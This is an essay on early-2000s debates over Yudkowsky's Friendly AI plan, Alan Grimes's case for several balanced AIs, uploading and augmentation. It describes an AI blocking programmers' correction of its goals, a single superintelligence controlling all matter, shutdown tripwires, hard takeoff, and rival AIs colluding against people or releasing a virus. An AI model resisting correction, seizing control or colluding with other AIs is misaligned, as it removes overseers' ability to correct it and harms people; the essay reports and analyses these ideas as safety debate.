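# Alan Grimes's dissent from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Friendly AI programme

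## Yudkowsky's plan and the SL4 list, 2000 to 2001

Alan Grimes was a programmer who wrote on mailing lists about AI and transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. In the early 2000s he opposed a plan by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to build one benevolent superintelligence and let it lead humanity. Yudkowsky called such a machine a "Friendly AI". In *AI project. =)*, a message to users of the programming system Squeak, Grimes (2002) described Friendly AIs as "designed to take over the universe", and he wanted several AIs in the world so that none of them could rule alone.

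Yudkowsky's plan took shape between 1999 and 2001, in two long documents and many mailing-list messages. Its goal was the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive events. People who worked to bring about a good Singularity called themselves Singularitarians. In July 2000 they gained an organisation, the non-profit Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

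### The SL4 list

Yudkowsky also started a mailing list, SL4, where part of the argument over his plan took place. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000, five months before the Institute existed. The name is short for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for attitudes to future technology. His *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* (2000) explains that the scale measured what a person could consider without being shocked, not how much they knew. Someone at level 2 could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair".

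An early member's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes SL4 as an offshoot of Extropians, an older transhumanist list. Yudkowsky had argued there that most people cannot think coherently about technology several shock levels above what they already know, and he wanted a place for those who could. The memoirist remembers Hal Finney, Eric Drexler, Ben Goertzel and Robin Hanson as big names of the period but is unsure which of them were on SL4. The main topic was whether an AI with general, human-like ability would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous, and the memoirist eventually agreed, though some members never did.

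Yudkowsky had run a narrower list before SL4. His charter for it, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), restricted membership and ruled out debate about the Singularity itself, since the members were there to help one another reach it "as fast as possible". SL4 did allow debate, but Yudkowsky wrote in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that the list usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". A member who wanted to reopen the question of whether anyone should build such a machine was presumably going against that preference.

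The messages survive online as individual web pages, which are awkward to search. Wei Dai, another participant, has a mirror on his site. In *SL4 in more legible format*, Ngo (2021) offered to pay someone to put the archive into a single file, and one respondent had to write a program to download it page by page.

### From an institute to a seed AI

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) defined success as "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe", where a transhuman is any mind smarter than a human one. Failure was any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. He thought AI was the best route to success and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, the likeliest cause of failure, so he planned to develop AI first. He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005. These dates were his guess at the deadline for beating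 more destructive technologies, and he said that neither was a forecast.

Yudkowsky planned first to found an institute. He pictured it starting with one or two full-time developers and growing to a couple of dozen staff, with most of the money eventually coming from Silicon Valley millionaires. The institute would then work towards a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use that added intelligence to redesign itself again. The closest precedent he could name was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had done promising work in game-playing and chip design. He thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, so he proposed to publish the core design as open-source software and build an industry around it, selling AI first as a tool for debugging programs.

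In a note added to the head of the document after the Institute's founding, Yudkowsky called large parts of it obsolete. He wrote that the AI industry might be unnecessary, that the Institute had no plans to develop in the open, and that a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He kept the older strategy as a fallback in case the problem turned out harder than he expected. Some programmers thought the turn to privacy was a mistake. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, Arctic Fox (2001) quoted Adrian Tymes warning Yudkowsky that a project of this size with private specifications was unlikely ever to become real. Arctic Fox also directed readers to SL4, where members had been discussing an open-source seed AI.

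Going private also left fewer people with a say, but public consent had never been a large part of the plan. Yudkowsky's safest path required politicians not to interfere and "citadels of technophobia" to be distracted. He was prepared to evade regulation by moving the open-source project to Australia or China if necessary. He doubted that this quiet path was available, because the idea of the Singularity would spread whether or not he spread it.

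Over the next two years, a careless AI project joined nanotechnology among the dangers Yudkowsky was racing to beat. In *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, Yudkowsky (2002) assumed that the outcome would be either a successful Singularity or human extinction, and he counted a hostile self-improving AI as extinction. He allowed that there were other ways to win, but Friendly AI seemed "the closest at hand".

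### Goals that accept correction

In the 1999 plan, the seed AI was to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a near-book-length work that the Institute published in June 2001, addresses what the AI would decide and why anyone should expect to like the decision. Yudkowsky starts from the premise that nobody can control a superintelligence by force or by keeping it ignorant, so it must have the right goals and keep them while it rewrites itself.

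A programmer will get an AI's goals wrong at the first attempt, and the AI has a reason to keep the goals it has. Suppose it has three goals and the programmers want to delete the third. Its future self will pursue all three if it blocks them, but only two if it lets them proceed. The AI judges both futures by its current goals, so it blocks the change, even without malice or an instinct for self-preservation. Making the AI want whatever satisfies its programmer does not help either. In one of Yudkowsky's comic dialogues, an AI with that goal offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

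Yudkowsky's solution, which he named "external reference semantics", was to make the AI uncertain about its own goals. The AI would treat them as a best guess about what "Friendliness" really refers to, something outside itself. It would treat what the programmers said as evidence about Friendliness, so it would have reason to want their corrections.

He gave a worked case. The AI is 90% confident that some action is Friendly. It also believes that its programmers usually speak up and are seldom wrong: if the action is unFriendly they will say so 90% of the time, and if it is Friendly they will mislabel it only once in ten thousand times. Now a programmer types that the action is unFriendly. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, the chance that the programmer is right is

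(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.0001) ≈ 99.9%.

One typed sentence has reversed the AI's strong opinion. Silence has a smaller effect. Because these programmers complain more readily than they praise, hearing nothing raises the AI's confidence from 90% to about 95%.

All of this depends on the AI believing that its programmers know what Friendliness is, and at first it believes this because they entered that belief too. Yudkowsky admitted the circularity, which he considered irreducible but not fatal. He also warned that a number attached to a goal isn't a probability just because someone calls it one. A badly built system of this sort would come to pursue whatever signal adjusts the numbers, which would bring back the original problem.

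Yudkowsky hoped that a properly structured AI would accept corrections and also repair its makers' own mistakes, philosophical as well as factual. Every competent team would then end up with much the same AI, whatever its members believed. If that worked, it would greatly weaken the complaint that a few programmers were imposing their values on everyone. He regarded complete convergence as an ideal and settled for "sufficient" convergence.

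A correspondent who signed himself Zero Powers objected that nobody can impose friendliness on a superior mind, just as genes have failed to control human beings, who now use contraception. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, replied that people escaped evolution's control because they evolved drives without the reasons for them, whereas a Friendly AI would understand why it had its goals and in what sense they could be mistaken. But he conceded that nobody can inspect a transhuman mind, and that the most anyone can check is whether the seed AI is "as good as a human" on its way into the Singularity.

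Yudkowsky feared a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or weeks, so he recommended that every self-improving program count its own improvements. If a program normally made 1,000 improvements a day and the count reached 50,000 with no programmer watching, it should stop improving itself; at 51,000 it should save its state and shut down. He called this a makeshift measure, since a mature AI would notice the switch and would have to agree with its purpose. Grimes wanted something similar for the small AI he was designing in 2002. He planned to control how fast it gained power and to treat it as "a highly untrusted user", lifting the restrictions as it grew. Yudkowsky expected that such restrictions would eventually stop working and only the AI's goals would matter.

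### The Sysop

Yudkowsky thought that past that point the AI should take all the power it could get. People fear power because evolution gave human beings a tendency to abuse it, and he saw no reason to expect the same of minds in general. He added that this conclusion depended on humans alone being corruptible by power.

Yudkowsky guessed that a Friendly superintelligence would become a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in the solar system that stops people from harming one another. The argument for having only one starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in separate communities, or polises. If every AI that reached superhuman ability founded a polis with its own rules, most would be decent, but sooner or later some AI would be an aggressor that swallowed everybody without strong defences. If the defences were perfect, the outcome might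 be worse, because nobody outside could stop a polis's rulers from torturing trillions of minds.

The first half of this argument assumes that the decent AIs that got there earlier cannot stop the aggressor, and a believer in a balance of power would dispute that. Elsewhere in the same work, Yudkowsky expected a community of equal Friendly AIs to police its own members with no undetected failures. He was writing about AIs that all began with sound goals, whereas the deck of cards includes other people's AIs. Even so, the passage is more compatible with a plurality of AIs than the card argument is. The problem of the sealed, evil polis is harder to answer.

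Three months before the book appeared, Yudkowsky (2001) described life under a Sysop in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*. Justin Corwin had asked whether he could run a simulation of roughly human-level minds, some of whom would suffer and all of whom he would delete at the end. Yudkowsky said he could not, at least not in enough detail to create real people. Corwin could not get around this by leaving, because his starship would consist of "SysopMatter", like everything else in the solar system, and so would whatever he built at the next star. None of this would show until he tried to hurt someone. Yudkowsky did suppose that unmodified biology could "probably be safely Sysop-free", so a person who kept an ordinary body might have no Sysop inside it. In the book, such people could stay on "Old Earth", while anyone who chose instead to upload, or move their mind into a computer, would get a six-billionth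 share of the solar system. But the Sysop would keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth as well, to make sure nobody there built a private hell.

Thirteen minutes after his first message, Yudkowsky (2001) sent a second to the same thread, answering Jim Fehlinger's question about what would happen if the Sysop went wrong at some point in eternity. He wrote that the Sysop was his prediction of what a Friendly superintelligence would choose, not part of the definition of Friendliness. If some catastrophe broke the arrangement, the superintelligence would give it up, and people could then leave in a lifeboat. Fehlinger had also asked whether one person could leave for a universe of their own beyond the Sysop's reach, whether two friends could go together, and whether everyone could agree to go and leave the Sysop behind. Yudkowsky quoted these questions at the foot of his message but did not reply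 to them, which left open whether people could leave a Sysop that was working as intended.

Yudkowsky carried the same distinction into the book. He treated whether there should be a Sysop as a factual question about consequences, which the AI would settle. If no single entity can be trusted with power, or if it is unsafe to stake everything on one system, a Friendly AI would recognise this and set up several independent civilisations. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks Yudkowsky has misjudged the consequences, but it does little to answer someone who doubts that the AI will be Friendly, because it relies on that AI's judgement.

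Jeff Bone made nearly that complaint on SL4 on 7 December 2001, in an exchange with Brian Atkins, who wrote for the Institute. Atkins said that the Institute was building not a Sysop but a seed mind with a low risk of unFriendliness, and that if this mind stayed Friendly it would not turn into anything "not worth the risks". Bone (2001), in *Re: Sysop yet again*, called this tautological. Atkins had also written that a Sysop was about creating "the most perfect universe possible", and Bone doubted that anyone could define that in a way most people would accept. He argued that safety always trades against liberty, citing the restrictions that followed the attacks of 11 September, and that it might be dangerous even to ask a superhuman power to provide safety. He also argued that safety could never be complete, citing an actuarial estimate that people free of disease, old age and violence would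 still live only about 600 years on average before an accident killed them.

Atkins replied to such objections that preventing even a tenth of the bad things in the world would be worth doing, and that the alternative was to wait until some other organisation released a riskier mind. Bone more or less accepted the second point. He wrote that he was "rooting for you guys" and wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, so his message is evidence of dissent among people who wanted the project to succeed. He also regarded a takeover by some superhuman power as "unavoidable", whereas Grimes, eight months later, wrote as though people could still prevent one.

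## Grimes on SL4: would humans be sidelined or replaced?

Even a takeover that harmed nobody might leave people with very little to do. They might have no say in what happened next, or survive only as software that remembered having been them. Anyone who disliked Yudkowsky's plan on those grounds could propose improving living people instead, so that they kept pace with the machines. No SL4 post in which Grimes argues any of this has been found, so the arguments here have to come from others who made them under their own names on SL4 and the Extropians list.

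Grimes's known remarks barely address whether humans would be sidelined or replaced. When someone on the Squeak list asked what his own AI would learn to do, Grimes joked that he wanted a "Personal Genie", something to help him move off-planet. A genie takes orders, so the person still decides what is worth doing.

Yudkowsky had already called Grimes's theory of AI, "insofar as it can be deciphered", junk on the Extropians list in February 2002. He did not call it a crackpot theory, because crackpots in physics contradict well-confirmed results and AI had hardly any to contradict. His criticism was about how Grimes hoped to build a mind and has no bearing on what would happen to people if somebody succeeded.

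### Who would decide

Eugen Leitl, arguing with Yudkowsky in June 2002, thought that a seed AI would belong to whoever built it: "If you make it, it's most assuredly yours. Not mine". Yudkowsky answered that causing an AI to exist is different from putting a personal stamp on it, and that avoiding the stamp was part of the problem. He hoped that every competent team would end up with much the same AI, but this only partly answers Leitl, because most people would still have had no part in choosing that AI, even if it bore nobody's stamp.

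Dan Clemmensen gave people a larger, though short-lived, role. In *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996), which Damien Broderick reposted to SL4 in January 2002, he predicted that the first superhuman intelligence would be a partnership between a computer system and one or more people. The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer stored, retrieved and calculated. He liked this route because it needed no breakthrough in neuroscience or the theory of thought, and each piece would be useful straight away. The computer would show its data as a moving picture, rather like the video game *Doom*, and the person would reply with a joystick and a microphone.

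The partnership would then rewrite its own software and, within a few hours, make the best possible use of every computer available to it. It would gain control of factories within three weeks. Clemmensen thought its growth after that would be beyond human comprehension. He warned that the first partners might have a racist or fundamentalist agenda, which would profoundly affect the system until it "outgrows" their ideas. So only a handful of people would help steer the future, and only for a few weeks. Everyone else might realise that their work no longer mattered and stop turning up while power and food supplies still depended on them.

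Clemmensen also saw no point in trying to design a good superintelligence. He thought that either a rival group would finish first or the superintelligence would turn out good or bad regardless of what its makers did, and that people who might have been saved would die in the meantime. His argument is weak where it assumes that the makers could not influence the outcome. He offers little support for this assumption, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* rests on the opposite one.

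By 2004, SL4 members were discussing a slower kind of displacement, in which people give themselves up voluntarily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had sent the list an essay on how evolution among future minds could end badly. Michael Wilson liked it and described how he thought the loss might happen in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He treated subjective experience and the sense of a unified self as by-products of a badly designed brain. He thought minds built without them would reach their goals more efficiently, which would put minds that kept them at a disadvantage. A Sysop could prevent the two kinds from attacking each other, but they would still compete in other ways unless something kept them apart. Wilson thought a divide between uploads and people who kept their bodies could be a very primitive version of that separation.

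Another member, Sebastian Hagen, had said that becoming an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. Wilson, who feared exactly this, replied that being less efficient only means things take longer, and once the competition was under control, "what's the hurry?" He wanted a rule that nobody could make such a change and then claim resources unless everyone it might affect understood and approved. If there was no process for getting that approval, he saw the danger as a reason to want a Sysop.

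That reverses the usual complaint, since here the single ruler protects people from replacement. But the argument works only if a highly intelligent mind can function without any subjective experience, and Jeff Medina, in the same thread, thought it an open question whether such a mind was possible even in theory.

### Would an upload be the same person?

Hagen expected to be around after he uploaded. Others on the lists doubted that anyone would be.

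People who share his confidence usually hold that a person is a pattern, a particular organisation of memory, character and thought, and that anything that continues the pattern continues the person. Goertzel (2002), in *Liberating Minds from Brains*, observed that someone who loses an arm, or a piece of brain along with a tumour, is still there afterwards, if perhaps a little different. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared uploading to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, provided they understand the language it uses. He accepted that some would doubt whether an upload felt anything, but said it would have to act as though it did, and he expected that to persuade many people. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, drew the most hopeful conclusion, that preserving a brain and uploading it later is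 "a cure for death".

The pattern view has some odd consequences. Christofer Bullsmith, whom Alex Ramonsky (2002) quoted in *Re: Uploading -- not quite what you want it to be?*, noted that if the essential self is a program, a clerk with a pencil and a very long toilet roll could run it too. A believer can accept this and add that the clerk would be hopelessly slow, but it is still hard to accept for anyone who adopted the view because it sounded like common sense.

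The rival view is that a copy is someone else. One contributor, in *RE: Wet Uploading Organism* (1996), wrote that making an immortal copy "doesn't appear to *me* as if it helps *me*". The case is clearest when the scan does no damage. A woman sits in a chair, a machine reads her brain, and a computer across the room starts up with all her memories. She is still in the chair. If the technician offers to kill her painlessly, on the grounds that she is safe in the computer, she has every reason to refuse. Yet a destructive scan produces the same computer and the same corpse, only in a different order. Someone who holds the pattern view can reply that one person briefly had two continuations, and that the death of either is a smaller loss than an ordinary death, though the woman might not find this consoling.

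Gradual replacement divides the two camps because it never leaves an original behind. A surgeon simulates a small clump of neurons and gives the patient a button that switches between the clump and its simulation. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and moves to the next. By the end, the whole brain is a machine and the patient has never lost consciousness. The contributor who saw no benefit in a copy was happy with this because, he said, "it would feel as if nothing has changed".

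Hal Finney asked a question that makes this position look unstable. In a message that Michael Lorrey (1996) quoted in *Re: Uploading*, Finney supposed that most people upload gradually, and that each of them, now a program on one machine, could shut down and restart from the same point on a larger one. He asked whether they would do so or insist on moving across one line of code at a time. Restarting means agreeing to be copied and switched off, which they refused at the start. If they insist on the slow transfer, they have to explain what the slowness preserves, since the program that arrives is identical either way. A 2015 paper listed by Carboncopies, an organisation with an interest in uploading, argues similarly that the two methods are equivalent as far as personal identity goes.

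However, even if the methods are equivalent, they could both preserve the person or both kill the patient, with gradual replacement doing so too slowly for anyone to identify the moment of death. The button can't show which is true, because the patient's report comes from the same machinery that the surgeon is replacing. A faithful simulation would produce the words "no difference" whether or not anything had been lost.

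The same problem would make the evidence from real uploads unreliable. In *Re: Incomplete Singularity* (2000), a contributor imagined a man called Anders whose jokes seem unemotional after he is uploaded and who has lost his old enthusiasm for transhumanism. He answers questions but never asks any, and after several years his friends and family declare him dead and a court agrees. This case is easy because anyone could see that something had gone wrong. A perfect copy would recommend the procedure to its friends even if the copy view were correct and everyone who had been uploaded had died.

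Some philosophers who want uploading to work have concluded that it won't. In a guest post for the blog *Futurisms*, Mark Gubrud previewed a philosophy professor's talk, "Why Uploading Will Not Work". The professor told Gubrud that he "would love to be uploaded". Gubrud thought the professor's critique was devastating, though not new.

Consent matters a great deal while the dispute is unsettled. Yudkowsky's scheme let people stay on Old Earth in their own bodies, so someone who thought that uploading was death could decline it. Robert Bradbury argued in April 2002 that uploading people without their agreement would violate self-direction, one of the Extropians' stated principles. Samantha Atkins (2002), in *Re: Definitions of friendliness?*, was less sure that consent should always decide. She asked what to do about a madman who will destroy himself and others but is too mad to accept treatment,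 and she supposed that a compassionate superintelligence might see many humans that way. She would not be surprised if such a being kept scans of everyone, current to within a fraction of a second, and used them to bring people back after a disaster. Lee Corbin agreed wholeheartedly.

On the pattern view, this is a backup with no downside, and refusing it would be foolish, but on the copy view the dead stay dead and the superintelligence replaces them with other people who have their memories. A Friendly AI would have to choose between these views before it could know whether it was rescuing anyone.

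### Improving people instead

Augmentation seems to avoid all this, because giving someone an implant doesn't require copying them. In July 2001 Finney defined a cyborg as an organism with cybernetic enhancements, though he admitted that the opportunities were still limited. The difficulty comes later, if augmented people are to keep pace with AI. Chalmers (2014), in a paper on uploading first published as part of a longer one in 2010, argued that matching the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably mean dispensing with the "biological core entirely". An augmented person who keeps upgrading is then going through gradual replacement, with longer gaps between operations. Chris Hind had guessed on the Extropians list in 1996 that most people would upload by degrees, because people were already thinking about designing augmentation tools.

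Someone who rejects uploading as death but wants augmented humans to keep up with the machines must either stop augmenting at some point and fall behind, or accept that a person can survive replacement if it is slow enough. If they accept that, they have to answer Finney. They can avoid this choice if something other than human ability keeps the machines in check.

People on the lists argued more about which route was safer and which would be ready in time. In July 1999 a contributor called den Otter described Yudkowsky's approach as creating a seed superintelligence and hoping that it would be kind, which he thought "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost exactly those words about trying to stop or slow down the Singularity. Den Otter preferred to develop uploading and then upload everyone involved in the project simultaneously, though he admitted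 this was "still far from ideal".

Den Otter's insistence that everyone upload at once makes sense in light of Yudkowsky's claim a month earlier that the first person to upload would bring the Singularity "on a silver platter", because someone could run that person faster. A team that uploaded one member at a time would therefore make the first one a ruler. Uploading the team together would share the advantage among its members, but everyone else would be in much the same position as under an AI. One contributor, who signed himself 'gene, had been cheerful about this in *Re: advantages of uploading* (1997). He wrote that atoms for circuitry would be scarce, and that somebody might take the ground under an unmodified person's feet, and their body too.

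A message in the thread *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000) gives the best reason for taking that risk. People can outsmart other uploads, or understand them and make deals with them, but they can't do either with a transhuman AI if they are merely human or are running on its hardware. This is a good argument for anyone who expects to be uploaded, but a much weaker one for someone who stays behind, since a sped-up human mind could become as hard to bargain with as an artificial one.

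The same message quotes an opponent, apparently Yudkowsky, defending a rough estimate of 30%, which seems to be the chance that the AI route would succeed. He admitted that the figure was "pulled out of the air" but thought anything below 10% or above 70% unjustifiable, the upper limit partly because of the Fermi paradox, the puzzling absence of any sign of alien civilisations. Those are alarming odds to accept on everyone's behalf, but Den Otter's alternative could fail too, and in 1999 Yudkowsky had thought that uploading even one person would require a Manhattan Project and take until about 2040.

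Biological enhancement looked nearer, but here too Yudkowsky doubted that it would arrive in time to matter. In *Intelligence enhancement*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted to see a reasonable probability that "meat-based transhumanity" would play any part in the Singularity before he discussed how to present it to the public. He argued that being able to alter DNA, like being able to alter ones and zeroes, did not tell anyone which alterations would produce intelligence. In *Re: Intelligence enhancement*, Mark Walker (2001) replied that biologists could already make specific changes to the genes that control the relative sizes of different parts of the brain. He granted that nobody knew what these changes would do to the organism, but said the purpose of making them was to find out.

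Walker addresses the charge that the changes would be arbitrary, but not the problem of speed. An experiment on a developing brain takes as long as the brain takes to develop, whereas a programmer can test a change to a program the same afternoon. Similarly, in 1996 Clemmensen could not see how genetic engineering would quickly produce greatly improved people. He also doubted implants, because the case for them rested on an assumption he considered unproven, that the brain had untapped potential and lacked only a faster connection to a computer.

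On 9 December 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see organisations pursue enhancement, and that he would gladly give them the ideas he had collected before he specialised in AI. His conditions were a budget of at least a hundred million dollars a year and some way round the legal problems with the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices. He added that humanity was not paying enough attention to fund such work, while "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computers kept getting more powerful. Neither this remark nor the 1999 exchange with den Otter is known to be a reply to Grimes.

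The remark survives in a comment under Yudkowsky's (2008) essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. The commenter, Dynamically_Linked, asked whether Yudkowsky had reconsidered AI as the best route once he saw how dangerous it was. Yudkowsky dates that realisation in the essay to late 2002, when he concluded that he had to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet." The commenter could not tell whether the remark about enhancement came before or after. If it came after, Yudkowsky still thought the world would not pay for enhancement even though he no longer believed he was ready to build the alternative.

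## One AI or several: Grimes's August 2002 argument and what followed

Grimes was planning his own AI when he wrote against Yudkowsky's. On 13 August 2002 he asked users of Squeak, a version of the programming language Smalltalk, how best to build a program that would behave like an imaginary person at a computer. He meant to give it a window of about 800 by 600 pixels, a keyboard and its own mouse pointer, confined to a fixed part of the window. The program would work out what was happening from the pixels alone, starting with simple learning toys and moving on to harder tasks. He wrote that he was starting the project partly because he had been reading "shocking" predictions about AI on the web.

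Gary Fisher answered Grimes by imagining Smalltalk, a language written in itself, "teaching itself to itself". Somebody asked what it would be teaching itself to do, and Grimes replied with his joke about a personal genie before turning to what he called "serious business". He wrote that "in a pinch" he would use his AI to fight other AIs, such as "Eliezer's psychotic 'friendly AI'". If AI turned out even a tenth as powerful as the projections he had read, he wanted to "make damn sure that there is more than one of them around". He argued that no AI, however benevolent, should have free rein over the world, and that only a balance of power could guarantee people's freedom, an idea he credited to America's founding fathers.

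The case takes up only a few sentences. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will be so powerful that an AI with no equal could do as it liked with the world.
2. People's freedom is not secure while any one agent can do as it likes with the world, even if that agent is benevolent.
3. Only other AIs of similar power could hold such an AI in check.
4. Therefore people's freedom requires several AIs in balance.

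Grimes doesn't state the third step, but his argument needs it, because if people or governments could do the checking, he would have no reason to want a second AI. He disagrees with Yudkowsky on the second step, because a proof that an AI was Friendly would not refute it. He never explains why he calls Friendly AI "psychotic", and his argument doesn't depend on the insult.

Grimes's own project fits his argument badly, because an AI kept under restrictions and allowed to gain power only slowly would probably be weaker than the AI he wanted it to fight.

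The replies on the Squeak list addressed the first step. Raimundas Vaitkevicius told Grimes that his goals were nice but that AI was very far from ruling the world. Jecel Assumpcao Jr joked that AIs would be a tenth as powerful as projected five years before the projected date. The arithmetic holds if computing power doubles every eighteen months, in which case Grimes's caution conceded very little, since a tenfold overestimate would mean a delay of only five years. The next day Grimes wrote that existing machines might be too slow for a practical AI but should be good enough to validate his ideas.

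### Would a benevolent ruler still be a master?

The founding fathers give Grimes less support than he wanted. In Federalist No. 51 (1788), James Madison argued that government needs checks because rulers are not angels, and he allowed that angels would not need them. Yudkowsky was, in effect, trying to build an angel. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by someone who works on AI safety, makes a similar appeal to American history. The post rejects AI dictators, "benevolent or otherwise", and credits the country's survival to checks and balances, since not all its presidents have been saints. This is a good reason to distrust an AI that might be flawed, but Grimes also objected to a flawless one, and he needed a different argument for that.

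Yudkowsky had answered a similar objection two months earlier, on 9 June 2002, in a message to the Extropians list titled *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* (Yudkowsky 2002). He was replying to Eugen Leitl, who feared that a small group would write its own idea of a consensus into an AI. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would treat its programmers as a sample of humanity. It would study their moral judgements, infer the process that produced them, and discard whatever was peculiar to the programmers. He meant this to keep his "personal stamp" off the AI. This addresses the fear of a maker's bias but not the fear of a single ruler, because an AI without its makers' biases could still be the only power in the world.

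Leitl made this second complaint too. He said his chief objection was to how the AI would enforce its rules, whatever they were, and he called absolute enforcement "intrinsically evil". Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil. He saw no moral difference between making it physically impossible to shoot someone and threatening the shooter with life in prison, except that the first works better and involves no retribution. But he agreed that an AI that adjusted people's minds so that they never planned a shooting would be entirely evil. He also thought that several entities with "root access", or full control over the physical world, could easily leave people with fewer choices than a single one would, because people might then need very harsh social rules to protect themselves. As in *Creating Friendly AI*, he left the question to the AI itself, which he said need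 not become a sole ruler.

The comparison with physics is the weakest of these replies. Gravity restricts everyone, but a ruler, unlike gravity, can later decide to restrict one person more than another.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, builds a full argument on this difference in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He starts from Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone else dominates them, meaning that the other person can interfere in their choices without being forced to take their interests into account. This is true even if the other person never interferes. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, and, as Sparrow puts it, "The pets of kind owners are still pets". He adds that people dominated by an AI would spend their time trying to please it, as many employees do with a boss who can make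 trouble for them on a whim.

Sparrow considers an AI that always asks people what they want and listens to the answer, but he argues that this is not enough unless people can also stop it. The final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and most writers on superintelligence assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He then considers an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions "to their limits", but holds that people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI were incapable of wanting to harm them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such an AI, or that it would count as an agent, and he points out that fixing its motives would also make permanent any mistake it had about people's interests.

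Sparrow's answer about the guaranteed AI sets a very demanding standard. If people dominate you whenever they could harm you if they wanted to, then your neighbours dominate you now, since enough of them acting together could overpower you. Laws and courts restrain them, but those also depend on people. The standard is also a problem for Grimes, because a group of AIs that could agree to rule people would dominate them even if it never agreed to. Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider whether to do research at all if it might lead to superintelligence. He does not propose rival AIs.

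### How long a balance could last

Someone who prefers several AIs to one may not be able to keep several for long. The AIs can balance each other only if they are similar in strength, and whether they stay similar depends on how fast they improve.

Suppose two AIs improve at the same rate and one starts 30 days before the other. If ability doubles every day, the leader is 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as able as its rival. If ability doubles once a year, the leader is only about 6% more able (2^(30/365) ≈ 1.06). Two or three rivals acting together could probably restrain an AI that was 6% ahead, but no alliance could restrain one that was a billion times as able, and that AI would also have had a month to stop the second project from finishing.

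SL4 members disagreed about which of these scenarios to expect. In a May 2003 message quoted in Hibbard's *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Ben Goertzel called this the key division in an argument over AI safety. One camp thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely after a radical insight in AI design and a favourable run of self-improvement. The other expected a soft takeoff, in which people would approach true AI gradually and have time for regulation and peer review. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

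Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. People need decades of experience before they use their intelligence well, and he thought a superintelligence might need more experience than a person, even if it learned faster. He wanted governments to regulate AI in the meantime, and he trusted safe AIs to design more intelligent ones and check one another's designs. This resembles Grimes's balance but is milder. Hibbard's AIs would check one another, but they would all already have human happiness as their goal, whereas Grimes wanted several AIs because he would not trust any of them with the world.

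Yudkowsky had told Leitl that the Singularity "wants to be a hard takeoff" because smart minds build smarter ones. He was replying to Leitl's argument that people could influence the number of places where the process started and the strength of its feedback. Both matter for a balance of power, which requires several starting points and slow growth. Yudkowsky asked how anyone would influence them ("Act of Congress? Waving magic wand?"). Grimes did not answer this question in his message either.

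A later proposal relies on a balance of power among states before any AI takes off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) criticises plans for one project to win a monopoly over advanced AI, arguing that rival states would act to prevent it, and recommends deterrence modelled on the Cold War. Deterrence might stop a leader before its AI took off, but it would be much less useful afterwards. It would also rely on governments, which Grimes did not mention, to keep the leader in check.

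### Whether rival AIs would protect people

Evenly matched AIs might come to terms with one another and leave people out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if two AIs can reach their goals more easily by working together at people's expense, it is rational for them to do so. They might also find cooperation easier than people do, since they could communicate faster and perhaps inspect each other's workings. The US Constitution is an uncomfortable precedent. It balanced the states and the branches of government against one another, which protected those with enough power to take part, but the bargain that made this possible also protected slavery.

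The AIs might fight instead, which could be just as bad. The same paper describes a hostile AI that secretly prepares a contagious, lethal virus and releases it. Several friendly superintelligences might not be able to protect people from it, because attack may be much easier than defence. Adding AIs for balance also raises the chance that one of them will be hostile.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) works out how far competition between AIs could help people. In his model, people and AIs divide one unit of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce without people. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them no more than their cooperation is worth to it, so the human share is at most 1 − θ. Competition among several AIs to work with people can raise the share to that limit but no higher.

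Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive when people use them, so that people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before. While the AIs depend on people for half their output, the limit is 50%, and people can benefit from the competition. Once the AIs can produce 90% of their output alone, the limit is 10%, which is half of what people need, and more bidders would not raise it.

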